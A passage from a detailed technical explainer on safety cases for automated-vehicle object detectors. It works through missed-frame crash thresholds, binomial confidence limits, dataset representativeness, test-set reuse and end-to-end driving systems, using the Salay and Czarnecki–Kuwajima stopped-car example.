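The analysts therefore group the sequences by total duration of interruption and look for the worst case in each group. Czarnecki and Kuwajima rely on a theorem, which they state without proof, that a single interruption can always do more damage than several shorter ones with the same total length. In one of their examples, two interruptions totalling 4 seconds lead to an impact at 6 m/s, as does a single interruption of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment.

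This gives the shortest total interruption for each impact speed, and so for each severity class of ISO 26262:

| Severity class | Impact speed (m/s) | Shortest total interruption (s) |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | 0 to 5.3 | 1.97 to 2.29 |
| S1 | 5.3 to 7.8 | 2.29 to 2.76 |
| S2 | 7.8 to 10.3 | 2.76 to 3.57 |
| S3 | 10.3 to 15 | 3.57 to 7.83 |

The limit of 19 steps for any crash comes from the 1.97 seconds in the top row, rounded down to be safe. The kinematics used above to get 0.48 seconds also gives the 1.97, 2.29 and 2.76 seconds, but it puts the boundary between S2 and S3 at 3.37 seconds instead of the published 3.57. An interruption of 3.37 seconds that begins at 6.9 m/s, 29 metres from the car, ends in an impact at 10.3 m/s. By this calculation, an S3 crash becomes possible at 34 interrupted steps, two fewer than the published 36.

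The speed ranges come from injury statistics for belted front-seat occupants of the automated vehicle, so they do not cover the people in the stopped car. For the occupants they do cover, the ranges are cautious because Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the full impact speed. Injury depends on the change in the occupants' own vehicle's speed, which is only about half the impact speed when two cars of equal mass collide. The full impact speed is about right for hitting a lorry or a bus.

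Grouping by duration is also conservative. The two interruptions total 4 seconds, which exceeds the limit for S3, but the impact at 6 m/s is only S1. Limiting how often the total exceeds 36 steps therefore also limits how often S3 crashes happen, although 34 steps would be safer. The count also includes many milder crashes and some harmless approaches.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima modelled six scenarios in this way, including a slower vehicle merging in front and a failure to yield at a junction with stop signs. In some of them, the natural pattern is a run of consecutive faulty steps, or such a run right at the start. Braking too weakly was much less dangerous than not braking at all. A vehicle that always brakes at half the required rate overshoots its stopping point by less than 2 metres, because the policy keeps recalculating how hard it must brake.

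### Working backward to the detector

The backward half of the method uses weakest preconditions, an idea from program verification. The weakest precondition of a result is the set of all inputs that produce it. Programmers usually look for the inputs that keep a program correct, but here the analysts look for every input that leads to a dangerous interruption of braking.

Filling in the template starts with the planner. When the tracker reports no car, the planner's formula gives a very low required braking, so the vehicle accelerates or holds its speed. Each step without a track therefore interrupts braking for one step, and the weakest precondition is exactly the same pattern as the interruption, at least 19 steps without a track.

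The tracker is harder to describe because the number of steps it loses depends on how the misses are grouped. If it bridges the first nine misses of each run, a run of 28 misses leaves 19 steps without a track, but two separate runs of 14 leave only 10. An exact description would have to list all the dangerous groupings, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the broader pattern of at least 19 misses. This pattern also includes fifty isolated misses, even though the tracker would bridge them all.

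The limit is 19 rather than 28 because the model treats the car as undetected before the scenario begins, so misses from the first frame onward reach the planner without bridging. This assumption avoids the gap in the 14-miss derivation but makes the limit much lower than most approaches need.

The backward analysis stops at the detector, whose error rates developers have to estimate by testing. ISO 21448 also calls for identifying the triggering conditions, which are the circumstances that cause a hazardous error. Czarnecki and Kuwajima doubt that this is always possible or even necessary, since a network may miss an object because of something in the background that is hard to describe. They would instead measure the error rate separately under each perception condition, without needing to know what causes the errors.

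### Checking the model in simulation

Because such a simple model might not match the real vehicle, Czarnecki and Kuwajima compared it with WISE-ADS, a complete driving system from their university, in a detailed simulator. The simulator represents a 2015 Lincoln MKZ, and earlier track tests had shown that the simulated car's braking is close to the real car's. For the comparison, they adjusted the simple model to match the car's measured accelerations and added its reaction delays.

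The adjusted model predicted that seven misses would be safe, or 16 if the tracker was already tracking the car. The researchers then intercepted the messages between the detector and the tracker and deleted the stopped car from consecutive frames, starting at the moment the model predicted would be worst. They repeated this 100 times for each number of frames from 23 to 27. With 23 misses there were no collisions. With 24, the vehicle crashed in 17% of runs, and with 27 it crashed in all of them.

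The model thus erred in the safe direction by seven frames, mainly because the simulated vehicle, on losing track of the car, accelerated less than the model assumed. This fits the table above, where assuming no acceleration raises the limit from 14 misses to 20.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima conclude that a safety case for this vehicle can limit the probability of 24 or more misses within 56 frames, whereas the earlier case study used 14 within 55. The evidence for the higher number is somewhat weaker. If none of 100 simulation runs ends in a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. The simulations also covered only consecutive misses, so for scattered misses the limit still depends on the theorem about single interruptions. The choice of starting moment matters less, since moving the start of the interruption by 2 or 3 metres in the stopped-car example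 changes the tolerable duration by about a hundredth of a second.

The 500 runs took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer. The researchers estimate that they would have needed orders of magnitude more runs without a model to supply the worst moment and the critical range of lengths.

### Driving systems without readable interfaces

The backward analysis needs a readable list of boxes between detector and tracker, and many newer driving systems don't produce one. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the British company Wayve trains a single network for the whole driving task and that Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, acknowledged that the modular approach had been "so much easier to debug".

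Some end-to-end systems still have recognisable parts. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) regard the 2023 system UniAD as a turning point. It has parts for detection, tracking, prediction and planning, but its developers organised them all around the final planning objective. Czarnecki and Kuwajima cite UniAD as a system their method cannot handle, because its parts exchange internal numbers rather than boxes.

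Developers can add a decoder that turns those numbers into boxes. GM's *Compound AI* combines end-to-end training with decoders that produce readable tracks and maps. Waymo's *demonstrably safe ai for autonomous driving* (2025) describes a model whose components exchange learned representations. The model also produces objects and road elements, which Waymo uses to check the system's output while it drives.

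Such readouts help with debugging and monitoring, but they do not restore the 14-miss argument. In the modular system, the planner cannot react to a car without a box, whereas in a system with a decoder, it may react to a car the decoder omits or ignore one the decoder shows. Guan and colleagues note that correct intermediate outputs do not guarantee a safe action.

Another approach is to put a separate check after the planner. Waymo (2026) describes an independent AI-based layer that monitors every trajectory its driving system proposes, and calls this choice "non-negotiable" for operating safely at scale. Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, also argued against relying on a single network in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo has an interest in this argument because it competes with companies that rely on a single network.

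A monitor that is too strict makes the vehicle freeze in traffic, while one that is too lenient prevents little. Guan and colleagues therefore want developers to report what triggers the monitor, how often it intervenes and how this affects progress and comfort. An emergency-braking monitor with its own object detector would restore a readable interface, and the analysis of missed frames would apply to that detector. The safety case would then have to show that the monitor can stop the vehicle in time whatever the main network does.

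Researchers have also begun to write safety arguments for end-to-end systems themselves. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) worked with Wayve on an assurance case for Wayve's single-network system. They divide the argument by stages of development and then by factors such as people, methods and materials, which gives at least 150 sub-arguments. In the parts they present, the evidence concerns the quality of the process. For example, the claim that suitable people plan the tests is supported by their résumés and a report confirming that each person is qualified. A well-run process makes a safe vehicle more likely, but this evidence can't be used to derive a crash rate.

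*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers vehicles that also take spoken or written instructions from passengers. VLA stands for vision-language-action, a type of model that turns images and text into driving commands. The paper's templates are for arguing that the system rejects dangerous instructions, such as reversing towards a pedestrian, and accepts safe ones. They divide each claim by driving situation, much as ISCaP does, but the claims contain no probabilities, and the example system drives only in a simulator. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends hazard analysis to the whole life of an end-to-end system, from data collection to deployment. This can reveal hazards that analysts would miss if they studied only the finished vehicle, but it does not supply the missing link between component errors and crashes.

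The vehicle-level half of MoSAFE still applies to these systems because it depends only on how the vehicle moves. Engineers can still calculate that an interruption of 0.48 seconds is dangerous, but they then have to measure how often the complete system produces one. These tests need a realistic simulator or a real road. Recordings are not enough, because once the vehicle stops braking, it soon reaches positions that the recorded vehicle never occupied. Showing with 95% confidence that dangerous interruptions occur in fewer than one approach in 10,000 would require about 30,000 approaches without one.

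## Where does the evidence for each leaf claim come from?

Three teams would normally fill in the leaf claims. The vehicle team knows the hazards and how often they arise. The integration team, which fits the detector into the vehicle, knows how the tracker and planner react to errors. The detector's developers have the labelled test data. For the stopped car, Salay and colleagues use these values:

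| Leaf claim | Who supplies it | Kind of evidence | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | Vehicle team | Completeness of the hazard analysis | Left open |
| Exposure | Vehicle team | Assumed distance between stopped cars | 0.0022 per frame |
| Necessity | Integration team | Safety analysis and simulation | Treated as 0 |
| Crash rate | Integration team | None, because it is the worst case | 1 |
| Share of crowded scenes | Integration team | Frame counts in a public dataset | 2.7% to 4.3% |
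| Miss rate, uncrowded | Detector's developers | Test on 1,479 labelled frames | At most 0.067 |
| Miss rate, crowded | Detector's developers | Test on 67 labelled frames | At most 0.110 |

Only the last three rows come from counting anything. The others are assumptions, analysis or a deliberate worst case.

### Values borrowed from the vehicle's safety case

The evidence for the exposure and the residual is in the vehicle's safety case, so the perception module refers to it through away solutions. This makes sense for exposure, because the detector doesn't affect how often other people stop their cars and the vehicle team needs the same figure for hazards such as brake failure.

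The case study has no real vehicle-level safety case to borrow from. Salay and colleagues therefore assume a stopped car at every intersection and an intersection every 500 metres. At top speed the vehicle covers 1.11 metres per frame, so about one frame in 450 is the last frame of an approach:

e = 1.11 / 500 = 0.0022

Using the top speed is cautious, because a slower vehicle spends more frames on the same 500 metres. The 500 metres is harder to defend, because delivery vans also stop between intersections, and a stopped car every 250 metres would double the exposure. Creeping queues matter less, because an approach that begins below 2.8 m/s (10 km/h) takes fewer than 14 frames and so cannot contain 14 misses.

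Data from recorded driving could replace the guess. Czarnecki and Kuwajima see road testing mainly as a way to find scenarios the analysts overlooked and to collect data, including on how often each condition occurs.

A borrowed value is valid only for the conditions it was estimated under. Salvi and colleagues reuse the 0.0022, along with its 40 km/h and 500 metres, for a camera-based detector whose permitted conditions include highways, snow and night. On a highway the vehicle covers more ground per frame but meets far fewer stopped cars, so the true exposure could be higher or lower. An away reference should state these conditions along with the value.

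For the residual, Salay and colleagues suggest starting from a list of pre-crash scenarios compiled for the US road safety agency NHTSA. These scenarios account for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, leaving 0.6%. Using that figure means assuming that automated vehicles crash in the same kinds of situations as human drivers, and that unreported crashes don't matter. The 0.6% is also a share of crashes, so an analyst would have to multiply it by a crash rate before adding it to the other limits. The case study analyses only one scenario and leaves the residual as an unknown.

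The frame-level miss rates are also borrowed, from the detector's own safety case, which may not exist. ISO 26262 classes parts as QM (quality management) if they need no safety measures beyond ordinary good practice. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) uses case studies to argue that perception software in this class can still cause hazardous behaviour. According to the paper, manufacturers that want to comply with ISO/PAS 8800, ISO's 2024 guidance on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, have to reassess such parts. If nobody has reassessed a QM detector, the integration team may have no test evidence to cite.

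### Safety analysis and injected errors

Salay and colleagues recommend supporting the necessity claim, that no crash happens without the misperception pattern, with fault tree analysis and with failure mode and effects analysis, which works forwards from each way a component can fail. Their own argument for the stopped car relies on the 14-miss calculation.

Salay and colleagues conclude that the probability of a crash without the pattern is approximately zero, to allow for small errors in the analysis, but the template requires it to be exactly zero. It is not exactly zero, because five misses can be enough to cause a crash when a car comes into view late. Salay and colleagues propose simulating randomly chosen approaches and checking that every approach that ends in a crash contains the pattern. This check could have exposed the problem, but only if the random approaches included cars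 just around a corner.

The crash rate of 1 needs no evidence. For a lower value, Salay and colleagues suggest injecting random error sequences that fit the pattern into simulated approaches and counting the crashes. The result depends heavily on how the sequences are generated. If exactly 14 misses fall at random among 55 frames, the probability that all 14 are consecutive, as they must be to interrupt braking for long enough, is about 1 in 100 billion. Almost every simulated approach would end safely. But if a particular car is hard to detect, a real detector may miss it many times in a row, so the injected sequences have to resemble the ones the detector actually produces. The crash rate then depends on the detector, and developers must measure it again whenever they retrain, unless they keep it at 1.

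A safety case that needs a crash rate from simulation has to use a method that estimates the probability of failure. Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide automated testing into methods of this kind, methods that search for any failure, and methods that search for the most likely failure. The two search methods are good at finding crashes, but they steer towards dangerous inputs, so the share of their runs that end in a crash can't be used as a crash rate.

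### Which conditions, and how common they are

To choose perception conditions, Salay and colleagues point to CV-HAZOP, a version of the hazard and operability study for computer vision. Analysts first model how the vision system gets from a scene to an output. They then apply guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of the model and ask what could disturb it. For a lidar, "less" returning light could mean dark paint, and "more" objects in view could mean crowding. The list is long, so the analysts remove entries that cannot occur in the operational design domain or have no bearing on the scenario, and merge the rest into a manageable set of conditions.

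Czarnecki and Kuwajima use existing classifications of roads, vehicles and weather to divide up the inputs a detector will meet. Lists of known causes of error can help them choose the divisions. Salvi and colleagues use an algorithm to group the conditions based on test results.

Salay and colleagues suggest estimating how common each condition is from weather bureau data for rain, visibility and sunlight, and from sales statistics for the colours and shapes of cars. They add that the figures depend on where the vehicle will drive. Both sources need some adjustment. Weather bureaus report how many hours it rains, but people may drive more or less in the rain. Sales statistics cover new cars, while many cars on the road are ten or more years old, so registration records would be a better guide to colour.

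The case study uses neither. It has one special condition, crowding, which Salay and colleagues define as more than 10 objects within 40 metres. They chose it on the assumption that the detector misses more in crowded scenes. They estimate its frequency from KITTI, a public dataset of labelled lidar and camera frames recorded in and around Karlsruhe, Germany. Crowded scenes make up 3.5% of the frames. A margin of 0.8 percentage points for sampling error gives a range of 2.7% to 4.3%, so the remaining, nominal share can be as high as 97.3%.

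This 3.5% is a share of all frames, but the leaf claim is about the share within the scenario. Of the 1,546 frames with a car ahead, 67 (4.3%) are crowded, which already reaches the earlier upper limit before allowing for sampling error. Applying the same formula to these counts gives a limit of 5.7%, which raises the weight of crowded scenes by about a third. Counting single frames also doesn't settle how to classify an approach that starts on an empty street and ends in a crowd.

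### A score that counts only dangerous misses

The miss rates are the template's risk-aware metric, applied to the car ahead:

m = frames containing the dangerous error / all test frames

The risk-aware metric can rank detectors in the opposite order from recall, as an invented example shows. Each of 100 frames contains nine cars parked at the roadside and one car directly ahead. Detector A finds every parked car but misses the car ahead in 20 frames. Detector B always finds the car ahead but misses 200 of the 900 parked cars. Recall is 98% for A and 80% for B, but the dangerous miss rate on the risk-aware metric is 20% for A and zero for B.

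For the stopped car, the metric is 1 minus recall, counting only the car ahead. It doesn't count false alarms, so a detector that reported a car in every position would get a perfect score. A vehicle using that detector would brake constantly and risk being hit from behind, which is a separate hazard that needs its own scenario and metric.

A detector reports an object only when its confidence is above a set threshold. Average precision covers every threshold, but a vehicle runs at one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false alarms, so the measured miss rate holds only for the threshold used in the test. The safety case has to specify that threshold along with the detector.

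The metric's published definition in Salay and colleagues contains a mistake, because its indicator equals 1 when the detector's output is *not* in the set of dangerous errors (∉). As written, the formula gives the share of frames without a dangerous error, so PointPillars would score about 0.95. Their text describes the metric as counting hazardous errors, and their reported values of 0.052 and 0.045 only make sense with ∈. Salvi and colleagues, who reuse the template, print the formula with hazardous misses counted, as intended. The mistake affects none of the results, but code based on Salay and colleagues' formula needs ∈ in place of ∉.

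### From a miss rate to an upper limit

PointPillars missed the car ahead in 5.2% of the 1,479 uncrowded frames and 4.5% of the 67 crowded ones. These are about 77 misses and 3 misses. A different sample of frames would have given slightly different rates, so Salay and colleagues add a margin:

margin = 2.58 × √(m(1 − m) / N)

Here N is the number of frames, and 2.58 is the multiplier for a 99% confidence interval. The margin is 1.5 percentage points for uncrowded scenes, which gives a limit of 6.7%, and 6.5 points for crowded scenes, which gives a limit of 11.0%. A 99% interval leaves half a percent on each side, so a limit at its upper end should be too low in only one test in 200.

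The formula approximates the binomial distribution, which describes the number of misses in N independent frames, with a normal distribution. Salay and colleagues consider this acceptable when N exceeds 30. But the approximation also needs enough misses, at least five or ten by a common rule of thumb. With three misses, the formula puts the lower end of the interval at minus 2%, an impossible miss rate. The upper end, 11.0%, is too low, because a test on 67 frames would still show three or fewer misses 5.4% of the time if the true miss rate in crowded scenes were 11.0%.

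The exact limit is the miss rate *p* at which three or fewer misses would have a probability of only 0.5%:

Σ C(67, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁷⁻ᵏ = 0.005, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

The solution is about 15.4%. The same calculation barely changes the limit for uncrowded scenes:

| Scenes | Misses | Frames | Measured rate | Limit, normal approximation | Limit, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrowded | 77 | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
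| Crowded | 3 | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 15.4% |

For crowded scenes, even a less demanding one-sided limit at 99% confidence is 14.2%. The difference from 11.0% greatly affects the claims higher in the argument, because the probability of 14 misses in one approach rises steeply with the miss rate.

The measured miss rate is lower in crowded scenes than in uncrowded ones, so the test does not support the assumption that crowding makes PointPillars worse. The limit for crowded scenes is high only because there are so few frames. With ten times as many crowded frames and the same miss rate, the exact limit would fall to about 7%. For this leaf, labelling more crowded scenes would be a cheaper first step than building a better detector.

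All these limits assume that the frames are independent draws, but frames from one drive often show the same street and the same cars. If the 67 crowded frames came from only ten streets, the test would provide much less information than 67 separate scenes would, and the true limit would be higher still. Developers can reduce the problem by sampling drives and using only a few frames from each.

### Do the test frames represent an approach to a stopped car?

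The claim is about frames where the vehicle is approaching a stopped car, but the test frames are all those with a car ahead, moving or stopped, at any test-vehicle speed. A confidence interval does not correct for this mismatch. Salay and colleagues accept it because they think neither the other car's motion nor the test vehicle's speed affects how well the detector does on a single frame.

A frame doesn't show speed, so this is plausible for two cars at the same distance. But speed and distance are correlated in traffic, and fewer laser pulses hit a distant car. In a comfortable stop from 40 km/h, about 40 of the 55 frames are taken within 20 metres of the stopped car. As an invented example, suppose the detector misses 1% of cars within 20 metres and 15% of those farther away. Its average miss rate over the approach is then about 5%. If half the test frames show cars beyond 20 metres,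 the test result is 8%, and if only a tenth do, it is 2.4%. The low result is the dangerous one because it makes the detector look better than it is. To avoid this, developers could weight the test frames so that each distance counts as much as it does in a real approach.

The conditions fit better, since the example covers clear summer days in a small German city and KITTI consists of daytime recordings from Karlsruhe. That match is easy to achieve when researchers can choose an operational design domain to suit the data they have. A manufacturer has to start with the places where it wants to operate and collect the data they require, and data on one city's streets and cars provides little evidence about another's.

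Even a dataset that matches current streets well will become outdated. KITTI dates from 2012, and streets now contain car models and electric scooters that did not exist then. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) criticises traditional machine learning for assuming that inputs come from one unchanging distribution, and warns that its algorithms break down when the distribution changes, as it inevitably does in practice. A leaf value also becomes unreliable when the distribution changes, so a safety case needs a date or a monitoring rule that determines when the developers must collect new frames.

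Cleaning the data can also make it less representative. Salvi and colleagues use 10,000 dashboard-camera images from the BDD100k dataset and remove those with undefined labels for conditions such as weather, which leaves 8,753. The removed eighth may include the hardest cases if the weather was left undefined because the images were too dark or blurred to label. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of these human labels strongly affects their results.

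ISO/PAS 8800 addresses such problems with requirements for the quality and completeness of data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes the document as shifting the focus of safety work from the implementation to the data and tools. According to the paper, the guidance assumes that someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component, but this has not happened for systems that drive themselves but may hand control back to a human. ISCaP attempts this conversion. It supplies the required miss rate, and ISO/PAS 8800 sets requirements for the data used to measure the actual rate.

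*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies the guidance's "Dataset V-Model" to a camera system that labels every pixel of an image. Developers treat the dataset as a safety-critical product with its own requirements, version numbers and tests. One requirement is for 10,000 fully annotated images. Reviewers check that the requirement is unambiguous, trace it back to the requirements for the AI system, and ask whether 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operational design domain. Tests also check that the data-preparation software enforces its stated limits exactly, including for values just above and below a threshold.

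These checks would catch many practical mistakes, such as a test result from an outdated version of the data. But developers cannot judge from a single total whether there is enough data, because each leaf claim relies on its own subset. If the data had the same proportions as KITTI, 10,000 frames would include roughly 200 crowded ones with a car ahead. At a 4.5% miss rate, the exact limit for crowded scenes would still be about 10%. Developers should start from the limit that the argument needs and set the number of frames separately for each leaf.

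### After retraining

Retraining the detector usually changes only the frame-level miss rates, with two exceptions. A crash rate below 1 may also change, because it may depend on the detector's error sequences, as explained above. Retraining can also change how misses follow one another, even if the miss rate stays the same, and the linking expression relies on an assumption about that pattern. If the developers retrain the detector for new surroundings, they also need new test frames and new values for exposure and the condition shares.

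Repeating the detector test on the same frames takes little effort, but the result becomes less trustworthy each time the developers use it to make a decision. Suppose they train 20 versions that all have the same true miss rate, test them on the same frames and keep the one with the lowest score. Each version's limit has a 0.5% chance of being too low. If the 20 results were independent, the chance that the chosen version's limit is too low would be almost 10%. Versions of the same detector tend to miss the same frames, so the real effect is probably smaller. It is larger if the developers study the missed frames and collect similar examples for training. If they add the missed frames themselves to the training set, the test is worthless. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* finds its statistical methods largely applicable to any technology, but calls for extra care with machine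 learning because of over-fitting, in which a model does well on the data used to develop it and worse on new data.

Using the test data to choose conditions has a similar effect. Salvi and colleagues exclude two groups of conditions in which their detector does badly, and appear to calculate the miss rates for the remaining groups from the same images. Some groups will look good partly by chance, so the limits need to be confirmed on images that weren't used to choose the groups.

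The usual protection is a sealed set of frames that the developers use only for the safety case. They record every test and replace the set after a fixed number of uses. KITTI cannot serve this purpose. Its creators withhold the labels of the official test set, so researchers commonly hold out 3,769 of the labelled training frames for their own tests. The margin of 0.8 points on the share of crowded scenes is consistent with a set of about that size. If the PointPillars figures come from these frames, researchers have been using the same frames for years to choose between detector designs.

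## How do the leaf values add up to a top-level hazard rate?

The calculation starts from the two limits on the miss rate, 6.7% of frames in uncrowded scenes and 11.0% in crowded ones. Each limit gives a probability that an approach to a stopped car contains enough misses to be dangerous. The hazard rate is a weighted average of the two probabilities, multiplied by how often such approaches occur.

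### From one frame to one approach

An approach fits the misperception pattern if the detector misses the car in at least 14 frames, and the longest approach has 55. Salay and colleagues assume that misses in different frames are independent, like tosses of a biased coin. The linking expression is then the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

F(p) = Σ C(55, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 14, 15, …, 55

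C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 55 frames contain the misses. There are about 4.35 trillion ways to place exactly 14 misses. At a miss rate of 6.7%, each has probability 0.067¹⁴ × 0.933⁴¹, or about 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁸, so together they contribute 9.3 × 10⁻⁶. The terms for 15 or more misses raise the total to 1.15 × 10⁻⁵. At a miss rate of 11.0%, the total is 2.06 × 10⁻³.

The limit for crowded scenes is 1.6 times the limit for uncrowded ones, but the resulting probability is about 180 times as high. Fourteen misses have to occur in one approach, so the formula raises the miss rate to the 14th power. An error of a few percentage points in a leaf value can therefore change the result by orders of magnitude.

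### From one approach to a crash rate

The next step weights the two probabilities by the upper limits on how common each kind of scene is:

0.973 × 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.043 × 2.06 × 10⁻³ = 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ + 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ = 9.98 × 10⁻⁵

This is the limit on the pattern rate, *m*. Multiplying it by the crash rate of 1 and the exposure of 0.0022 gives 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ per frame, so the top claim becomes:

γ_C = γ_res + 2.20 × 10⁻⁷

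Because γ_res is still unknown, the number is an upper bound only on the rate of crashes into stopped cars after missed detections. The detector could also cause other crashes.

Salay and colleagues stop at the figure per frame, which is hard to judge. At ten frames a second, 40 km/h and one approach every 500 metres, it converts as follows:

| Unit | Upper limit on crashes | At most one crash per |
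|---|---|---|
| Frame | 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.5 million frames |
| Approach | 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ | 10,000 approaches |
| Hour | 0.008 | 126 hours |
| Kilometre | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5,000 km |

The figure per approach doesn't depend on exposure. The figure per kilometre depends on the assumed 500 metres between approaches, and the figure per hour also depends on speed. A vehicle that averages 20 km/h makes half as many approaches per hour as one that averages 40 km/h, so its hourly limit is half as high.

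Salvi and colleagues multiply their values in the same way but skip the binomial step, so their limit for a camera-based detector is far higher, at 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame.

Combining several limits also reduces confidence in the result. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* gives the rule from ISO 21448 for a product of two estimates. If the first has a chance α₁ of being wrong and the second α₂, the product is right with probability at least 1 − (α₁ + α₂). In the stopped-car example, each miss-rate limit should have a 0.5% chance of being too low, and the range for the share of crowded scenes has a 1% chance of missing the true value, which would leave at least 98% confidence. But the miss-rate limit for crowded scenes really has a 5.4% chance of being too low, so the guaranteed confidence is only about 93%, even if every other assumption is correct.

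### An upper bound under mostly cautious assumptions

The evidence can only rule out crash rates above one per 5,000 km, and several assumptions raise that limit. The most obvious is that every approach with 14 misses ends in a crash, although the tracker would bridge many of those misses. The automatic emergency braking example in ISO 21448 similarly assumes that every unintended braking causes harm. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* notes that a more conservative criterion generally takes more effort to meet.

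Assuming that every approach begins at top speed has an even larger effect. An approach that begins at half the top speed lasts 27 frames. At a miss rate of 11.0%, the probability of 14 misses in 27 frames is about 2 × 10⁻⁷, roughly 10,000 times lower than in 55 frames. If half of all approaches began at that speed, the limit would fall by almost half.

The exposure figure is less clearly cautious, because it assumes a stopped car at every intersection but also assumes that intersections are 500 metres apart. According to *A Multi-Scale Analysis of 27,000 Urban Street Networks* (2017), the average street segment in a typical American urban area is 160 metres long, and even the urban area with the longest segments averages 226 metres. With a stopped car every 160 metres, the limit would be one crash per 1,600 km. If the vehicle meets a stopped car at one intersection in three, which seems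 plausible for a small city, the 500-metre figure is about right but leaves little safety margin.

A few choices make the limit too low:

| Correction | Effect on the limit per approach |
|---|---|
| The longest approach has 56 frames, not 55 | 21% higher |
| Crowded scenes make up as much as 5.7% of frames with a car ahead, not 4.3% | 29% higher |
| The tracker drops the car at the ninth miss, so 13 misses are enough | 3 times as high |
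| Every approach begins with the car coming into view late, so five initial misses are enough | 2% higher |

The gap in the necessity claim is a flaw in the logic, but the last row shows that it barely affects this total. The probability of five misses in the first five frames is 0.067⁵ in uncrowded scenes and 0.11⁵ in crowded ones, which adds about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per approach. Like the rest of the calculation, this figure assumes that misses are independent.

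Changes to the vehicle can have much larger effects. With emergency braking at 8 m/s² instead of 2.86 m/s², a crash takes at least 19 misses. With the same detector and test data, the limit then falls by a factor of about 700, to one crash per 3.5 million km.

One way to judge the strength of the published limit is to ask how much driving would establish it directly. ISO 21448 gives a formula for the distance a vehicle must cover without an event:

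distance = −ln(α) / A

Here A is the highest acceptable rate, and α is the permitted chance that a vehicle with a worse rate passes the test. For one crash per 5,000 km and α = 5%, the required crash-free distance is 15,000 km. A single test car could drive that in about 375 hours, and its record would cover every kind of crash, including kinds that no analyst thought of. The published limit is so weak that the calculation saves little testing. The calculation is more useful at much lower rates, because establishing one crash per 850,000 km by driving would take about 2.5 million crash-free kilometres.

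### What 67 frames do to the result

Crowded scenes supply 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ of the 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or 89%, although PointPillars did no worse in them than elsewhere. They dominate because their limit includes a wide margin for the small sample. Repeating the calculation with other treatments of the margin shows how much depends on it:

| Values used | Miss rate, uncrowded | Miss rate, crowded | Limit or estimate per approach | Part from crowded scenes | One crash per |
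|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured values, no margins | 5.2% | 4.5% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.6% | 850,000 km |
| Published limits | 6.7% | 11.0% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 89% | 5,000 km |
| Exact binomial limits | 6.9% | 15.4% | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 99% | 320 km |

All three rows use the same detector and test results. The first row is a best estimate with no allowance for sampling error, so it should not appear in a safety case as a limit. The published figure is about 170 times higher, entirely because it includes margins for sampling error. Replacing the normal approximation for the miss rates with exact limits raises the figure by another factor of 16.

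The normal approximation is often unreliable in small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of language-model tests, where the statistics of right and wrong answers are the same. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the approximation for large samples.) They set a known success rate and counted how often the interval contained it. With 100 questions per test, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

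The approximate interval has zero width when a test has no errors. If PointPillars had found the car in all 67 crowded frames, the formula would have given a margin of zero, and crowded scenes would have added nothing to the total. The exact upper limit on the miss rate for zero misses in 67 frames is 7.6%.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact method too cautious in general. They prefer either the Wilson score interval, which is a corrected form of the normal approximation, or a Bayesian interval that treats all miss rates as equally likely beforehand. For three misses in 67 frames, the upper limit is 16.0% by the Wilson method and 15.2% by the Bayesian one. Any of the three methods would be defensible, and all of them give upper limits well above 11.0%.

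Developers could also avoid the small sample by not splitting the data. Together, the two groups have 80 misses in 1,546 frames, which gives a limit of 6.6% with the original formula and about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. Splitting the data by crowding therefore made the limit ten times higher, although crowding made no visible difference to the detector.

But the split is useful because an average over all frames would hardly show a 20% miss rate in crowded scenes. If that were the true rate, about one crowded approach in five would fit the pattern. Three misses in 67 test frames make 20% very unlikely, but they don't rule out lower rates that are still high enough to matter.

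### More data or a better detector?

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the upper limit, but the best estimate of their share of the risk is 0.6%. The 89% is therefore not a good reason to retrain the detector on crowded scenes.

Labelling more crowded frames would lower the limit much faster. With 670 crowded frames instead of 67 and the same miss rate, the total based on exact limits would fall from 1.6 × 10⁻³ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ per approach, or one crash per 30,000 km. A new detector that missed nothing in the original 67 frames would give a slightly higher total, about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵.

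After that, uncrowded scenes would supply 95% of the limit. Ten times as many uncrowded frames would bring the total down to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, or one crash per 200,000 km. More data of the same kind could not bring it below the best estimate of one per 850,000 km. Going lower would take a better detector or a more tolerant vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* notes that estimating the failure rates of reliable components accurately takes large amounts of data. A better detector would therefore also need a larger test to prove its quality.

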